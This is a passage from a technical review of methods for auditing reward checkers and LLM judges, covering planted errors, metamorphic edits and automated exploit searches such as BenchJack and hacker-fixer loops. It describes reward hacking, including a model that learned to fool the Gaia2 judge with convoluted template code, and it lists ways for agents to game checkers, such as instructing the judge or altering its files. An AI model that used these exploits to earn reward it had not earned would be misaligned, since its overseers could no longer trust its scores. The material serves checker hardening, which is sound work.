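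The clearest case is MedAgentBench, a simulated system of patient records. When an agent submits an order, the tool replies that the request "executed successfully", but no code in the benchmark changes a record. The grader treats this reply as evidence that the order went through. The benchmark's published success rate for such tasks therefore measures whether the agent composed the right request. The MedAgentBench paper describes this simplification, but the agent's instructions don't mention it.

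In τ²-bench's telephone-company tasks, a tool that adds mobile data should refuse if the customer's line is suspended, but that check had been disabled. Bellibatlu and colleagues took the 1,120 tasks whose reference solution uses the tool and edited each solution to suspend the line, add the data, and then reactivate the line. The grader gave all 1,120 runs full reward. After the researchers restored the check, the tool refused to add the data and all 1,120 runs failed.

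The experiment made one edited run for each of the 1,120 eligible tasks, so that number doesn't measure how often agents run into the fault. None of the original reference solutions triggers the fault. The experiment shows that the grader can't detect this error when it occurs.

A fault in the airline tasks shows how a reference solution can hide an error. When an agent cancels a booking, the tool doesn't release the seats. The grader compares the agent's final database with the one the reference solution produces, but the reference solution uses the same faulty tool. If both runs cancel the booking, the databases match because both have the same wrong seat count. A simulated spreadsheet that miscalculates a formula could mislead a financial checker in the same way.

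When Bellibatlu and colleagues planted errors in the real tools, the contract checker detected 11 and missed 33. In 29 of the misses, the contract had a condition covering the error, but the faulty tool behaved the same as the correct one in every test case. Even when a rubric covers an error, a builder should test the checker with work containing it.

### Ten thousand faults in GPU programs

The largest experiment of this type involves programs for graphics processors, a field far from office work. KernelBench tests short programs of this kind, called kernels, by running each one on a few random inputs and accepting any output close enough to the reference. Some developers also use its verdicts as training rewards. In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) used fixed rules to plant 10,303 faults in correct kernels for 188 problems.

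They discarded mutants that didn't compile, duplicated another mutant or behaved like the original, which left 8,253. They then counted only the 7,384 with a *witness*, an input on which the mutant fails and the correct kernel passes. A witness shows that the mutant is wrong by the benchmark's own standard, so nobody had to judge it. Of these 7,384 mutants, the official check missed 1,248, or 16.9%.

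| Type of fault | Mutants with a witness | Missed by the official check |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, such as a plus turned into a minus | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Reading or writing the wrong position | 749 | 14.4% |
| Wrong logic, such as how to break ties | 858 | 14.9% |
| Mistakes at the edges of the data | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Parallel steps out of order | 400 | 27.8% |
| Too little numerical precision | 271 | 78.6% |

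The overall share missed depends heavily on the mix of error types. Arithmetic faults make up almost half of the total and are the easiest to catch. If all six types counted equally, the share missed would be 28%. A financial checker's mutation score would look similarly good if most of the mutants were altered totals, so a builder should report the score for each type of error.

Many faults escaped because of the official inputs, which are often random numbers between 0 and 1. A mistake in handling negative numbers never appears with such inputs, however many the tester draws. Other faults escaped because the tolerance was too loose. In one problem, the output is 393,216 numbers that average about 0.0000025, but the check accepts errors of up to 0.01, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes.

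Checkers for professional work can have the same problem with tolerances. Suppose the task is to value a group of companies, the correct total is $2 billion, and the checker accepts any answer within 1%. An analyst who leaves out a subsidiary worth $15 million still passes. An auditor who only doubled or halved the total would miss this, so some of the planted errors should be close to the tolerance.

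Harsher tests can also reject correct work. Du and colleagues reconstructed a published method that tries inputs of widely varying size, and it rejected correct kernels 107 times. Two correct kernels may round their sums differently, and with large inputs the difference can exceed the tolerance.

Choosing inputs well worked better than adding more. Two inputs per problem, selected because they caught many mutants, detected 98.0% of the faults, while five of the official random inputs detected 83.1%. When the researchers selected the two inputs using half of the mutants and tested them on the other half, the inputs still detected 94.8%.

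They also asked a language model to write test inputs for 1,154 faults that the official tests had missed. The model caught 42.9% of them when told only that tests may miss subtle bugs, 57.3% when shown ten of the actual faults, and 61.0% when given a description of the types of fault and the safe range of inputs, though that last condition also allowed more attempts. When a builder uses a model to write an audit, a good list of error types may be at least as useful as a few examples.

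### Defects planted in written answers

A written answer comes with no proof that a program can check, so Mubric, the system by Yang and colleagues, uses language models for nearly every decision. To write its 201 mutation operators, a model grouped the defects found in real answers by how they change an answer and which quality they damage. For example, 34 of the operators omit something, 27 break the logic and 24 fabricate information. Each operator has a condition for when it applies and an instruction for introducing the defect, such as keeping the conclusion but making one step of the reasoning invalid.

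The system then improves the rubric for a new task in a loop:

1. One model writes a rubric from the task description, and another writes a reference answer.
2. A model picks the operators that suit the task and makes one defective copy of the answer with each.
3. A verifier model confirms that the defect is present and that it makes the answer worse.
4. The judge scores the reference answer and the copies.
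5. If the rubric penalizes a defect too little, a model clarifies a criterion, changes a weight or adds a criterion.
6. The system tests the new rubric on the same defective copies and keeps it only if it penalizes them more.

The judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4, and the weighted total runs from 0 to 100. A defect counts as detected if the total falls by at least 8 points or the score on any one criterion falls by at least 2.

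One task asks for an estimate of how many words people speak each day. The reference answer multiplies 130 words a minute by 60 minutes to get 7,800, and ends with 47 trillion words. The defective copy has 78,000 instead of 7,800 but still ends with 47 trillion. The original rubric required consistent arithmetic without major errors, yet the judge gave the copy full marks, and did so again in three repeat scorings.

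The system rewrote the criterion to require each intermediate calculation to follow from the assumptions and the final estimate to follow from those calculations. The copy's score on that criterion fell from 4 to 0, and its total fell from 100 to 82.35. A mutant may therefore survive because the judge failed to apply a criterion already in the rubric, and more specific wording may help. A valuation memo could contain the same type of error if its conclusion is right but a supporting calculation is wrong.

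Yang and colleagues tested the finished rubrics on 703 tasks, each with a better and a worse answer. A rubric was correct on a task if the better answer got the higher score. Averaged over two small judge models, Mubric's rubrics were correct on 57.27% of tasks, and those from the best competing method on 49.78%. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time, so these results look poor.

These accuracy figures may understate how well the rubrics work, because two answers can get the same score. The Mubric paper gives no rule for ties, but one competing method was correct only 17% of the time on one set of tasks, far below what guessing would achieve. The most plausible explanation is that ties counted as errors. If so, Mubric's rubrics ranked 57% of pairs correctly, and the other 43% were either tied or ranked the wrong way round. If ties made up 20 of those 43 percentage points, for example,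 the rubrics would be right on about 72% of the pairs they separated.

In training, a tie gives the policy no information about which attempt was better, but a reversal favours the worse attempt, so a builder who evaluates a rubric on such pairs should report ties and reversals separately. A rubric that fails to score the better answer higher in about four out of ten pairs is a poor reward whether the failures are ties or reversals, although these judges were small models and the benchmarks include pairs that differ only subtly.

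A comparison with one of the judge models isolates the effect of the mutants.

| Version of the rubric | Correct pairs |
|---|---|
| Original rubric | 47.94% |
| A model revises it without seeing any mutants | 45.38% |
| Revised using mutation operators invented for each task | 44.24% |
| Revised using the 201 operators from real defects | 51.78% |

The improvement over the original rubric is about 27 tasks out of 703. Invented operators made the rubrics slightly worse, which supports basing planted errors on mistakes that models have made, but this is a single experiment with a weak judge. The tasks cover science and mathematics, programming, following instructions and general conversation. They include no set of legal or financial tasks, and a lawyer would probably look for different defects.

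The loop also never tests good answers written in a different way, so it would keep a new criterion that catches the planted defect but also penalizes sound work. A builder who copies the method should include harmless edits in step 6.

### Gaia2's tests and the exploit in training

Gaia2 is Meta's benchmark of 1,120 tasks in a simulated smartphone. Its checker, described in *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), compares the agent's write actions with those in a reference solution. It requires an exact match on details such as which email the agent answered, and uses an LLM judge to compare the wording of messages.

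The checker first tests whether the agent used each writing tool as many times as the reference solution did. This would catch a duplicate payment request like Abrich's, but it also rejects some reasonable alternatives, such as sending the same message through a different messaging app than the reference solution used.

To test the checker, the researchers edited the reference actions in ways they knew would either keep the run correct or make it wrong, and compared the verdicts. They don't report how many edits they tried or how many the checker got right. They point out that these tests catch only behaviour somebody anticipated, and that edited runs may not resemble what agents do.

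For that reason they also labelled 450 agent runs by hand. The checker matched 98% of the labels, and 99% of the runs it accepted were correct. A simpler judge, which received all the actions and criteria in one prompt, matched 72%, and only 53% of the runs it accepted were correct. These figures imply that the simpler judge accepted roughly a third of the wrong runs.

When Froger and colleagues used an early version of the checker as a training reward, the model learned to exploit it in search tasks, where the only write is the final message to the user. The model filled this message with increasingly complicated code. In one example, the user asked which contact appeared in the most calendar events. The model replied with convoluted template commands that never named anyone, and the judge accepted the message. The researchers stopped the exploit by adding a general check on the style of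 messages.

The paper doesn't say whether the checker passed the tests with edited reference actions before or after the exploit appeared. The exploit is therefore not evidence that such tests failed, and the 450 labelled runs don't show that agreement with experts failed to predict it. But changing a name or deleting a sentence in a correct message would not have produced anything like this exploit. An auditor would have had to think of it or let a model search for it.

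### Which errors survive, and who decides that they are errors

The studies differ most in how they establish that a mutant is wrong.

| Study | What the researchers edited | What shows that a mutant is wrong | Errors that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrich | Actions in a correct run | The saved state | Duplicate records, extra form entries |
| Bellibatlu and colleagues | Actions in a correct run | The tool's published description | Adding data to a suspended line |
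| Du and colleagues | Correct program code | An input on which the mutant fails | Low precision, edge cases, parallel steps out of order |
| Yang and colleagues | A model's answer | A verifier model | False facts and bad steps in otherwise good answers |
| Froger and colleagues | Actions in a reference solution | The researchers' knowledge of the edit | Not reported |

Checkers that inspect records seem to catch missing and wrong work reliably when they specify exactly which record to expect. Abrich and Sun both found that checkers were weakest at catching unrequested changes. This makes sense because people write checkers from the request, which gives them no reason to test for duplicates or unrelated edits. Abrich warns, however, that the difference is partly due to where the audit looked.

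I would not assume that the good result for omissions applies to memos, because a memo can leave out a caveat that no criterion mentions, while a database task has a fixed list of required fields. An LLM judge may also miss unrequested changes. Abrich cites a test called AgentHorizon, which compared several judges on runs with harmful side effects. The judge that was best at spotting these identified the mistake in only 24.1% of 232 runs.

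Evidence is most convincing when a program can check it, but requiring this limits which errors an auditor can plant. Du and colleagues could prove that every mutant they counted was wrong only because a kernel runs and returns numbers that a program can check. Yang and colleagues could plant much subtler defects, but they relied on a language model to decide whether the defects mattered, and that model may overlook the same things as the judge.

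For legal and financial work, an auditor can get some of both advantages by starting with errors that can be checked against the source files. If a lease gives the tenant 90 days and the edited memo says 60, anyone can confirm the mistake by opening the lease. The same applies to a wrong share count or a payment entered twice. Experts are better used on edits that need judgment, such as a weaker warning about a risk or a valuation method that doesn't suit the company.

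## Experiments that change an answer and watch the judge's score

Several research groups have run metamorphic tests on LLM judges, editing an answer and comparing the judge's scores for the original and edited versions. Most use essays, summaries or safety benchmarks, and only a few use financial or legal work.

### A fixed list of edits

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool from the RAND Corporation that applies the same set of edits to any answer a judge has to score. It changes the layout, paraphrases the answer, makes it longer or shorter, or rewrites it so that the correct verdict reverses. It also submits identical copies. The table gives the percentage of scores that matched the expected one, averaged over four judges. The judges mostly answer yes or no on FORTRESS and HarmBench, which are safety benchmarks, and score the essays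 from 1 to 6.

| Edit | Student essays | FORTRESS | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical copy) | 38 | 83 | 68 |
| Layout only (three tests) | 35–53 | 73–83 | 50–62 |
| Paraphrase | 60 | 58 | 72 |
| Longer version | 43 | 65 | 77 |
| Rewritten to reverse the verdict | | 50 | 63 |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes affect judges more than wording changes do. The essay results don't support this well, because the judges did about as badly on unchanged essays as on reformatted ones. They probably did badly on both because it is hard to match the exact mark on a six-point scale. Each test also had only about ten samples per judge, so a single essay moves a judge's result by about ten percentage points.

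The last row is more worrying for training. On FORTRESS, the judges were right about only half of the answers that a model had rewritten to deserve the opposite verdict, which is no better than guessing.

### Why one relation can't serve every criterion

How a judge's score should change after an edit depends on the criterion the judge is applying. Suppose a memo advising a tenant on leaving an office lease early gives the correct notice period but omits the fee. Adding the fee should raise the score on a criterion about the fee, but not on one about the notice period. A fixed list of edits doesn't account for this, because it assumes that an edit should affect every judge's score in the same way.

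| Edit to the memo | Completeness | Concision | Agreement with the lease | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a correct sentence giving the fee | rises | falls or stays | stays | stays |
| Add a paragraph on the building's history | stays | falls | stays | stays |
| Change "90 days" to "60 days" | stays | stays | falls | stays |
| Run all the paragraphs together | stays | stays | stays | falls |

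A test that requires a longer memo to keep its score would therefore report a fault in a concision judge that correctly penalized the padding. The entry "falls or stays" shows that even one criterion can be unclear. The sentence about the fee should lower the score if the firm wants short memos, but not if it wants memos without padding. Someone has to decide which of these the criterion means before the test can find a fault.

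Testing only the total reward hides such differences. Suppose the sentence about the fee should gain three points for completeness and lose one for concision, for a net gain of two. A judge that ignores concision raises the total by three and still passes any test that only checks whether the total rises. The auditor should compare the verdicts on each criterion as well as the total.

### How SANE writes tests for a criterion

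Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, have an AI agent work out which edits suit a given criterion. The agent starts from six requirements that apply to any scorer. In their ordinary senses, these are:

- **Monotonicity:** more of the quality being scored should not lower the score.
- **Subadditivity:** two passages together should score no more than the sum of their separate scores.
- **Repeatability:** the same text should get the same score each time.
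- **Robustness:** irrelevant changes should not affect the score.
- **Dynamic range:** scores should spread out enough to separate very good work from very bad.
- **Calibration:** a score should match what it stands for, so that about 80% of the summaries with a 0.8 probability of being accurate really are accurate.

The process then has four steps:

1. The agent reads the criterion, the scorer's code and some example texts, and lists the abilities that a good scorer needs. For toxicity, one of these is recognizing insults that contain no swear words.
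2. It applies the requirements to each ability and writes *recipes*. A recipe consists of an edit and its expected effect on the score.
3. It carries out each recipe on example texts. In one case, it added a belittling remark about a residents' association to a neutral summary of a council discussion.
4. Another model checks the recipes and the edited texts, and the system discards the invalid ones.

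The expected relation for the insult is

$$s_{\text{edited}} \ge s_{\text{original}} - \varepsilon$$

where ε is a small allowance for noise. This is the weaker kind of directional relation, so a scorer that ignored the insult would pass.

The checking step makes three separate decisions. *A* is 1 if the recipe and its expected effect fit the criterion, *Z* is 1 if the edited text carries out the recipe, and *I* is 1 if the expected effect applies to this particular text. A test case is valid only if all three are 1, so the share of valid cases is

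$$\Pr(J) = \Pr(A)\,\Pr(Z \mid A)\,\Pr(I \mid A, Z)$$

For the lease memo, a recipe might be to delete a warning, which is expected to lower the completeness score. The recipe fits the criterion, and the editing model may delete the right sentence, but the memo is still complete if its summary repeats the warning. In that case *I* is 0, and a judge that gives the same score has made no error.

About 57% of SANE's candidate cases were valid, which is the product of its three factors (0.812, 0.708 and 0.987). The edits caused the largest loss, because 29% of the cases written from suitable recipes didn't carry out the requested change. Ludwick and Hsiao also ran the Judge Reliability Harness with the same generating model, Claude Opus 5. About 61% of its cases were valid, with factors of 0.714, 0.860 and 0.986.

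### How much better the tailored tests are

The comparison covered five scorers, one each for faithfulness to a source, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. A *family* is a recipe and its test cases. A family counts as validated if at least six of ten sampled cases are valid, and it finds a fault if the scorer violates the expected relation in at least one valid case.

| Stage | SANE | Judge Reliability Harness |
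|---|---|---|
| Recipes proposed, counted once per scorer | 133 | 35 |
| Recipes that fit the criterion | 108 | 25 |
| Validated families | 77 | 21 |
| Families that found a fault | 31 | 10 |

The harness's 25 suitable recipes include only seven distinct ones, reused across several scorers, whereas SANE's 108 are all distinct. SANE found faults in all five scorers, but the harness found none in the professionalism and toxicity scorers.

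SANE's advantage is the number and range of its tests. A smaller share of its validated families found a fault (40%, against 48% for the harness). If a family must have ten valid cases out of ten, SANE keeps 22 families, eight of which found a fault, and the harness keeps 14, seven of which found one.

Ludwick and Hsiao also tested whether the results help in choosing a judge. They ranked 11 models by the share of faithfulness tests they passed, and again by how well their scores separated faithful from unfaithful summaries according to human labels. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.852 with SANE's tests and 0.100 with the harness's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. With only 11 models, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 0.96 for SANE and from −0.5 to 0.7 for the harness. SANE also had 165 valid faithfulness cases and the harness only 55, which may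 account for some of the difference.

All the source texts were summaries of news stories, interviews and council meetings. Of the five criteria, faithfulness is closest to professional checking, because comparing a summary with an article is much like comparing a memo with a lease. But a summary is short and has one source, while a deal model may draw on dozens of files.

### Tests that are wrong themselves

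A model wrote SANE's tests, and three votes from GPT-5.2 decided whether each was valid. Votes from one model are likely to share its blind spots, and no person checked the decisions. Some of the faults SANE reports may therefore be faults in its tests.

Human review can make a large difference on long material. For AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, Dev and colleagues had a model edit 16 logs of an agent's work so that each broke the rubric. The reviewer had to change 14 of them, mainly because the editing model's safety training interfered with the edits. The reviewer changed only two of the 16 logs edited to satisfy the rubric.

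The false alarm rate averaged about 38% in the large study of language models by Cho and colleagues. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), which describes the software, reports that the rate varied from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task. The most common cause of false alarms was an edit that changed too much or too little. In one test, a simulated spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile, but the test still required the same answer.

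Repeating a test doesn't expose false alarms caused by a bad edit. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 failed tests nine times. Of the false alarms that came from a bad edit, 46% failed on all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults. An auditor who keeps only the most consistent failures could therefore have a larger share of false alarms, so someone has to read the edited texts.

### When identical calls get different verdicts

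Repetition does help with judges whose verdicts vary on identical text. Setting the *temperature* to zero, so that a model always picks its most probable next word, reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), this setting lowered the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for one small judge and from 13.9% to 7.9% for another.

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) asked four judges which of two answers was better, running each judge ten times at temperature zero. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. On the comparisons where Gemini's verdict changed at all, the rate of change was about 40%. The variation mostly cancelled out in Gemini's overall ranking of models, but a training reward depends on individual verdicts.

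Rubric verdicts also vary between runs. In a spot check in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), an LLM judge gave the same verdict on 71 of 82 repeated judgments. The study also tested a model that returns the probability that an answer meets a criterion. Its verdicts changed between runs only on close calls, where the average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6.

An auditor who ignores this variation will report faults that don't exist. If a judge changes 5% of its verdicts at random, 200 pairs with harmless edits will produce about ten apparent violations. SANE's experiments ran each scorer once per input and counted a family as having found a fault if it had at least one violation. If chance alone caused violations in 3% of cases, a family of ten cases would have a 26% chance of containing at least one.

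A better method is to score both versions several times and compare the results. Suppose the judge accepts the original memo in nine of ten runs and the edited version in three of ten. If the edit had no effect on the judge, a difference at least that large would occur about 2% of the time. A difference of nine acceptances to seven could easily be noise.

*Beyond the Resumé* (Stuart, Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026), a study of job interviews, shows how much the design of a judge matters. In its system, a judge estimates the probability that an applicant is low, medium or high on each trait in a rubric. The researchers ran 540 metamorphic tests, each of which added one question and answer to an interview. One version of the judge made its estimates from scratch each time, and the other also received its previous estimates. The table gives the percentage of tests each version passed.

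| What the added exchange contained | Fresh estimates | With previous estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | 2 | 100 |
| Irrelevant material | 2 | 98 |
| Repetition | 0 | 87 |
| Evidence for a low / medium / high level | 92 / 72 / 95 | 90 / 88 / 97 |
| Something that undermined such evidence | 73 / 73 / 95 | 85 / 70 / 92 |

In the first three rows, a test failed if the probability of any level on any trait moved by more than 0.04. The first judge probably failed because its estimates vary from call to call, rather than because self-praise influenced it, but the study didn't repeat a test with identical input to confirm this. Random movement can also help a judge pass the tests in the last two rows, which require a probability to move in one direction. A reward checker normally scores each attempt from scratch, as the first judge did, so you can't make its scores more consistent by showing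 it an earlier estimate.

### Judges that miss changes of meaning

A judge's verdicts can be steady because it doesn't respond to changes in the answer. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) compared seven judges on harmless edits and on edits that altered the meaning. On average, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but responded to only 31.9% of the edits that altered the meaning. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to 56.1%.

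The judges noticed 44.5% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as changing "some" to "all", and 35.8% of those that changed tense or modality, such as changing "may" to "must". Lawyers care about these words because changing "may" to "must" can turn a tenant's option to leave after 90 days into an obligation.

An auditor can also change the criterion and leave the answer alone. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for 1,000 health conversations. The judge reversed its verdict for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because an answer can fail both versions of a criterion. For example, a memo that never mentions the landlord's consent fails whether the criterion requires it to say that the tenant needs consent or that the tenant doesn't. The test is conclusive only when an answer must meet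 exactly one of the two versions.

### Tests on financial and legal text

*MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in correct spreadsheets for seven financial-modelling tasks. The judge caught 50 of 54, including every wrong final calculation and every figure typed in where a formula belonged. It missed two of the four errors in colour scheme and both errors in *absolute references*, the markings that keep a cell address fixed when someone copies a formula. A reference error can leave every visible figure correct until a colleague extends the model by a year.

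The judge also received the reference solution, which makes a small planted difference easier to find. On complete spreadsheets made by AI agents, it agreed with 92% of 408 expert annotations. The planted-error test included no harmless edits, so it can't show whether the judge would reject a sound model just because its layout was different.

The evidence for law is less direct. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested judges on a mistake that matters greatly to lawyers, citing a document that has already been replaced. Their main data are technical internet standards, which replace one another much as regulations do. For each of 48 replacements, they wrote a wrong answer that cites the old standard after its replacement, and a correct version that changes only the date, to one before the replacement. Of two further correct answers, one cites the new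 standard and the other cites an older standard that a later document updated but did not replace.

The judges read summaries of both standards and, in some runs, a line from a register of replacements. When the register was correct, they caught nearly every outdated citation, as a simple lookup would. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the register, so it listed those old standards as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 affected errors each judge caught.

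| Judge | No register | Register says "in force" | Same, with a warning that the register is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The judges had evidence of the replacement but mostly followed the register. Changing the register's wording to "no replacement recorded", which is true, didn't restore the lost catches. The warning restored them for three of the judges, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5, for example, had wrongly objected to none of the 48 standards that were updated but still in force, and with the warning it objected to eight. A builder who gives a legal judge a list of current statutes can run the same test by deleting an entry and submitting a memo that cites the repealed law.

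Legal tests also need an agreed expected result. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compared the marks that three Thai bar examiners and 26 LLM judges gave the same 15 essay answers. Some answers reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the code, and the marking rules didn't cover that case. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave 1 or 2. Most LLM judges scored close to the two more generous examiners, and none consistently matched the stricter one.

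An auditor who deletes the key citation from a memo runs into the same disagreement. If the judge's score barely changes, that is a serious mistake by one examiner's standard but reasonable by the standard of the other two. The builder therefore has to specify in the rubric how much a missing citation should lower the score before the deletion can test the judge.

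## Automated searches for undeserved reward

Planted errors and edited answers test a checker only for mistakes that someone has already thought of. In an automated search, a program or model receives the task, sometimes with the checker's code, and tries to earn full reward without doing the work. The builder then studies the answers that the checker accepted.

### Fuzzing lax and strict checkers

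*Fuzzing* means using a program to generate many unusual inputs to see which ones cause trouble. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, fuzzed checkers for arithmetic answers, short programs and tool calls, which are structured requests for software to do something such as schedule a meeting. Each checker had a strict version and a lax version with planted bugs. The lax maths checker, for example, took the first number anywhere in the text as the answer.

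Over ten runs, the lax checkers accepted an average of 83% of wrong maths answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs. The strict ones accepted none. Ray also added the missing checks one at a time and measured the share of wrong work that still passed.

| Checker | Lax version | Share accepted after each added check |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 83% | answer marked as final: 23%; no contradictory answers: 23%; tight tolerance: 0% |
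| Tool calls | 87% | right tool: 75%; right values: 37%; no extra fields: 25%; no duplicate fields: 12%; no surrounding text: 0% |
| Programs | 55% | result returned, not just printed: 26%; hidden tests: 0% |

These rates don't apply to real checkers, because Ray wrote the bugs, the wrong answers that trigger them and the checks that catch them, and the tasks were toy problems such as reversing a string. The order of the checks also affects the results. The check for contradictory answers seems useless here, possibly because the check before it already catches many of the same answers.

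Ray then had a program submit answers from a fixed pool until the lax checker rewarded a wrong one. It succeeded within two queries in 94 of 100 maths trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials, and within four queries in every trial. Random picking would do about as well if three quarters of the pool earned undeserved reward, finding an example within two tries 94% of the time and within four tries 99.6%. It would take far longer against a checker that accepts only 1% of wrong work.

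Feedback makes a search more efficient. When Ray's program kept the wrong answers that had passed and varied them, every case in the next round passed the lax checker and failed the strict one. Before that, 51% to 89% of cases had done so, depending on the checker.

### What strictness costs

Ray also ran existing open-source checkers on some of the same cases. One of them, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong maths answers, while a stricter checker built on the algebra library SymPy accepted none. Neither rejected any of the 40 correct answers.

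In the ten disputed cases, the text contained the expected value, but not in the format that Ray's strict rule required. These cases are false positives only if the format is part of the task, and a client may not mind finding the right price in an ordinary sentence.

The stricter checker could also read only 76 of the 100 answers, compared with 90 for math-verify. It rejected no correct answers in this test, but it would probably reject some written in other formats.

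A third checker, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. Likewise, a judge that can't open spreadsheets and marks every criterion as unmet has a false positive rate of zero without having checked the work. A builder should therefore count unreadable work separately from work that the checker read and rejected.

### BenchJack's attacks on ten benchmarks

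Real benchmarks have unintentional flaws. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a system in which a coding agent audits a benchmark. The agent finds where an attempt's output reaches the scoring program, compares the design with eight known classes of flaw, then writes, runs and improves an attack. It can read all the code, but the attack must run the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run.

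BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks of programming, web, desktop and terminal work. It got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. An attack that does none of the work should score zero, so any points it gets when run confirm that it works.

The table lists the eight classes of flaw, with an invented equivalent of each for office work.

| Class of flaw | Possible equivalent in an office environment |
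|---|---|
| Agent and checker share a workspace | The agent can alter files the checker relies on |
| Answers within the agent's reach | The gold output is in the project folder |
| Checker runs the agent's content as code | The checker opens a workbook with macros enabled |
| Agent's text can instruct an LLM judge | A memo contains a message to the judge |
| Loose text matching | A list of many figures passes because one is right |
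| Gaps in the scoring logic | A file that crashes the checker counts as a pass |
| Checker trusts the agent's reports | A typed "balanced" passes without a recalculation |
| Unnecessary permissions | The agent can edit the client's source documents |

BenchJack rated most attacks on LLM judges and text matching as less severe than other attacks. That ranking probably doesn't hold for memos, because most of its ten benchmarks are scored by programs, while a memo's reward may depend entirely on a judge.

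Wang and colleagues also provide a checklist. One of its easiest tests to run is to submit an empty response to every task and investigate any task where that response scores above zero. The lease rubric described earlier would fail this test, since a blank page earned a quarter of the reward.

A second coding agent then patched the benchmarks. Almost all the original attacks stopped working, but when BenchJack attacked the patched versions from scratch, the share of tasks it could exploit had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. These four already had sound designs, for example keeping the agent well separated from the scorer. Three rounds of patching brought the share below 10% on all four, and to zero on two of them. The results don't show how much honest work the patched benchmarks still accept.

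### Attack and repair in a loop

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) first tested what attackers can do without seeing the checker. They used terminal tasks, in which an agent types commands to set up or repair a computer system. Three models received the task, its normal working environment and an instruction to find shortcuts. The models succeeded on 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%).

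To confirm the attacks, an LLM judge read the 4,848 attempts that had passed. It classified about three quarters as hacks and the rest as honest solutions. The researchers reviewed the first 49 affected tasks by hand and found no honest solutions among the attempts classified as hacks.

The share of exploitable tasks also depends on how researchers count. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same people, reports the same 3,632 successful attacks but finds 409 exploitable tasks out of 1,860. For the popular benchmark Terminal Bench 2.0, the count rises from 13 of 89 tasks to 47. The benchmarks share some tasks, so the two papers probably handled duplicates differently.

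One task often has several holes. In a task to set up a virtual display, attackers faked the software packages, the running process or the status report. Fixing one of these leaves the other two open, so Zhong and colleagues repeat the search after every repair:

1. An attacker, which can usually read the checker's code, gets up to three tries to earn full reward without doing the task.
2. A fixer changes the checker so that it rejects the successful attack.
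3. A solver attempts the task honestly. If it fails, the loop discards the change.

The loop runs for up to ten rounds. Zhong and colleagues estimate that all their repair runs and evaluations cost about $5,000 in model calls.

Zeng and colleagues first move the checker to a separate workspace and copy over only the files it needs to grade. They then accept a repair only if a reviewer finds that it hasn't changed the task, known good solutions still pass, and a new solver succeeds. The model calls cost an average of $1.45 to $4.42 per task.

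Both teams tested the repaired checkers against models stronger than those in the loop. The table gives results for attackers that received no hints and could not see the checker's code. KernelBench is the test of graphics-processor programs described earlier, and SETA is a collection of automatically generated terminal tasks.

| Setting | Successful attacks, before → after | Honest attempts accepted, before → after |
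|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, 77 terminal tasks | 39% → 17% | 76% → 65% |
| Zhong and colleagues, one KernelBench task | 76% → 0% | 98% → 0% |
| The same, after relaxing two rules | 76% → 0% | 98% → 98% |
| Zeng and colleagues, 102 terminal tasks | 70% → 12% | 93% → 91% |
| The same, without the tests of each repair | 70% → 8% | 93% → 71% |
| Zeng and colleagues, 155 SETA tasks | 90% → 35% | 95% → 90% |

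In the second row, the repaired checker rejects every attack, but also every honest solution. To save money, Zhong and colleagues had used a fixed reference solution instead of a solver. The fixer blocked a standard function that many honest programs need, and the reference solution still passed because it never calls that function. Someone building a legal or financial environment who tests a stricter rubric on a single gold output similarly risks approving a rubric that rejects other good work.

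Testing on several known solutions helps but isn't always enough. One of Zeng and colleagues' repairs accepted all 11 stored solutions to a task but then rejected a new one that needed an extra file. After the fixer corrected the mistake, all 12 kinds of solution could pass.

Changing the checker can't fix some tasks. In one, the agent must overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but in the test environment an ordinary deletion leaves the same visible result. A rubric that requires a lawyer to have read every contract has the same problem if the checker receives only the finished memo.

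### Screening tasks before training

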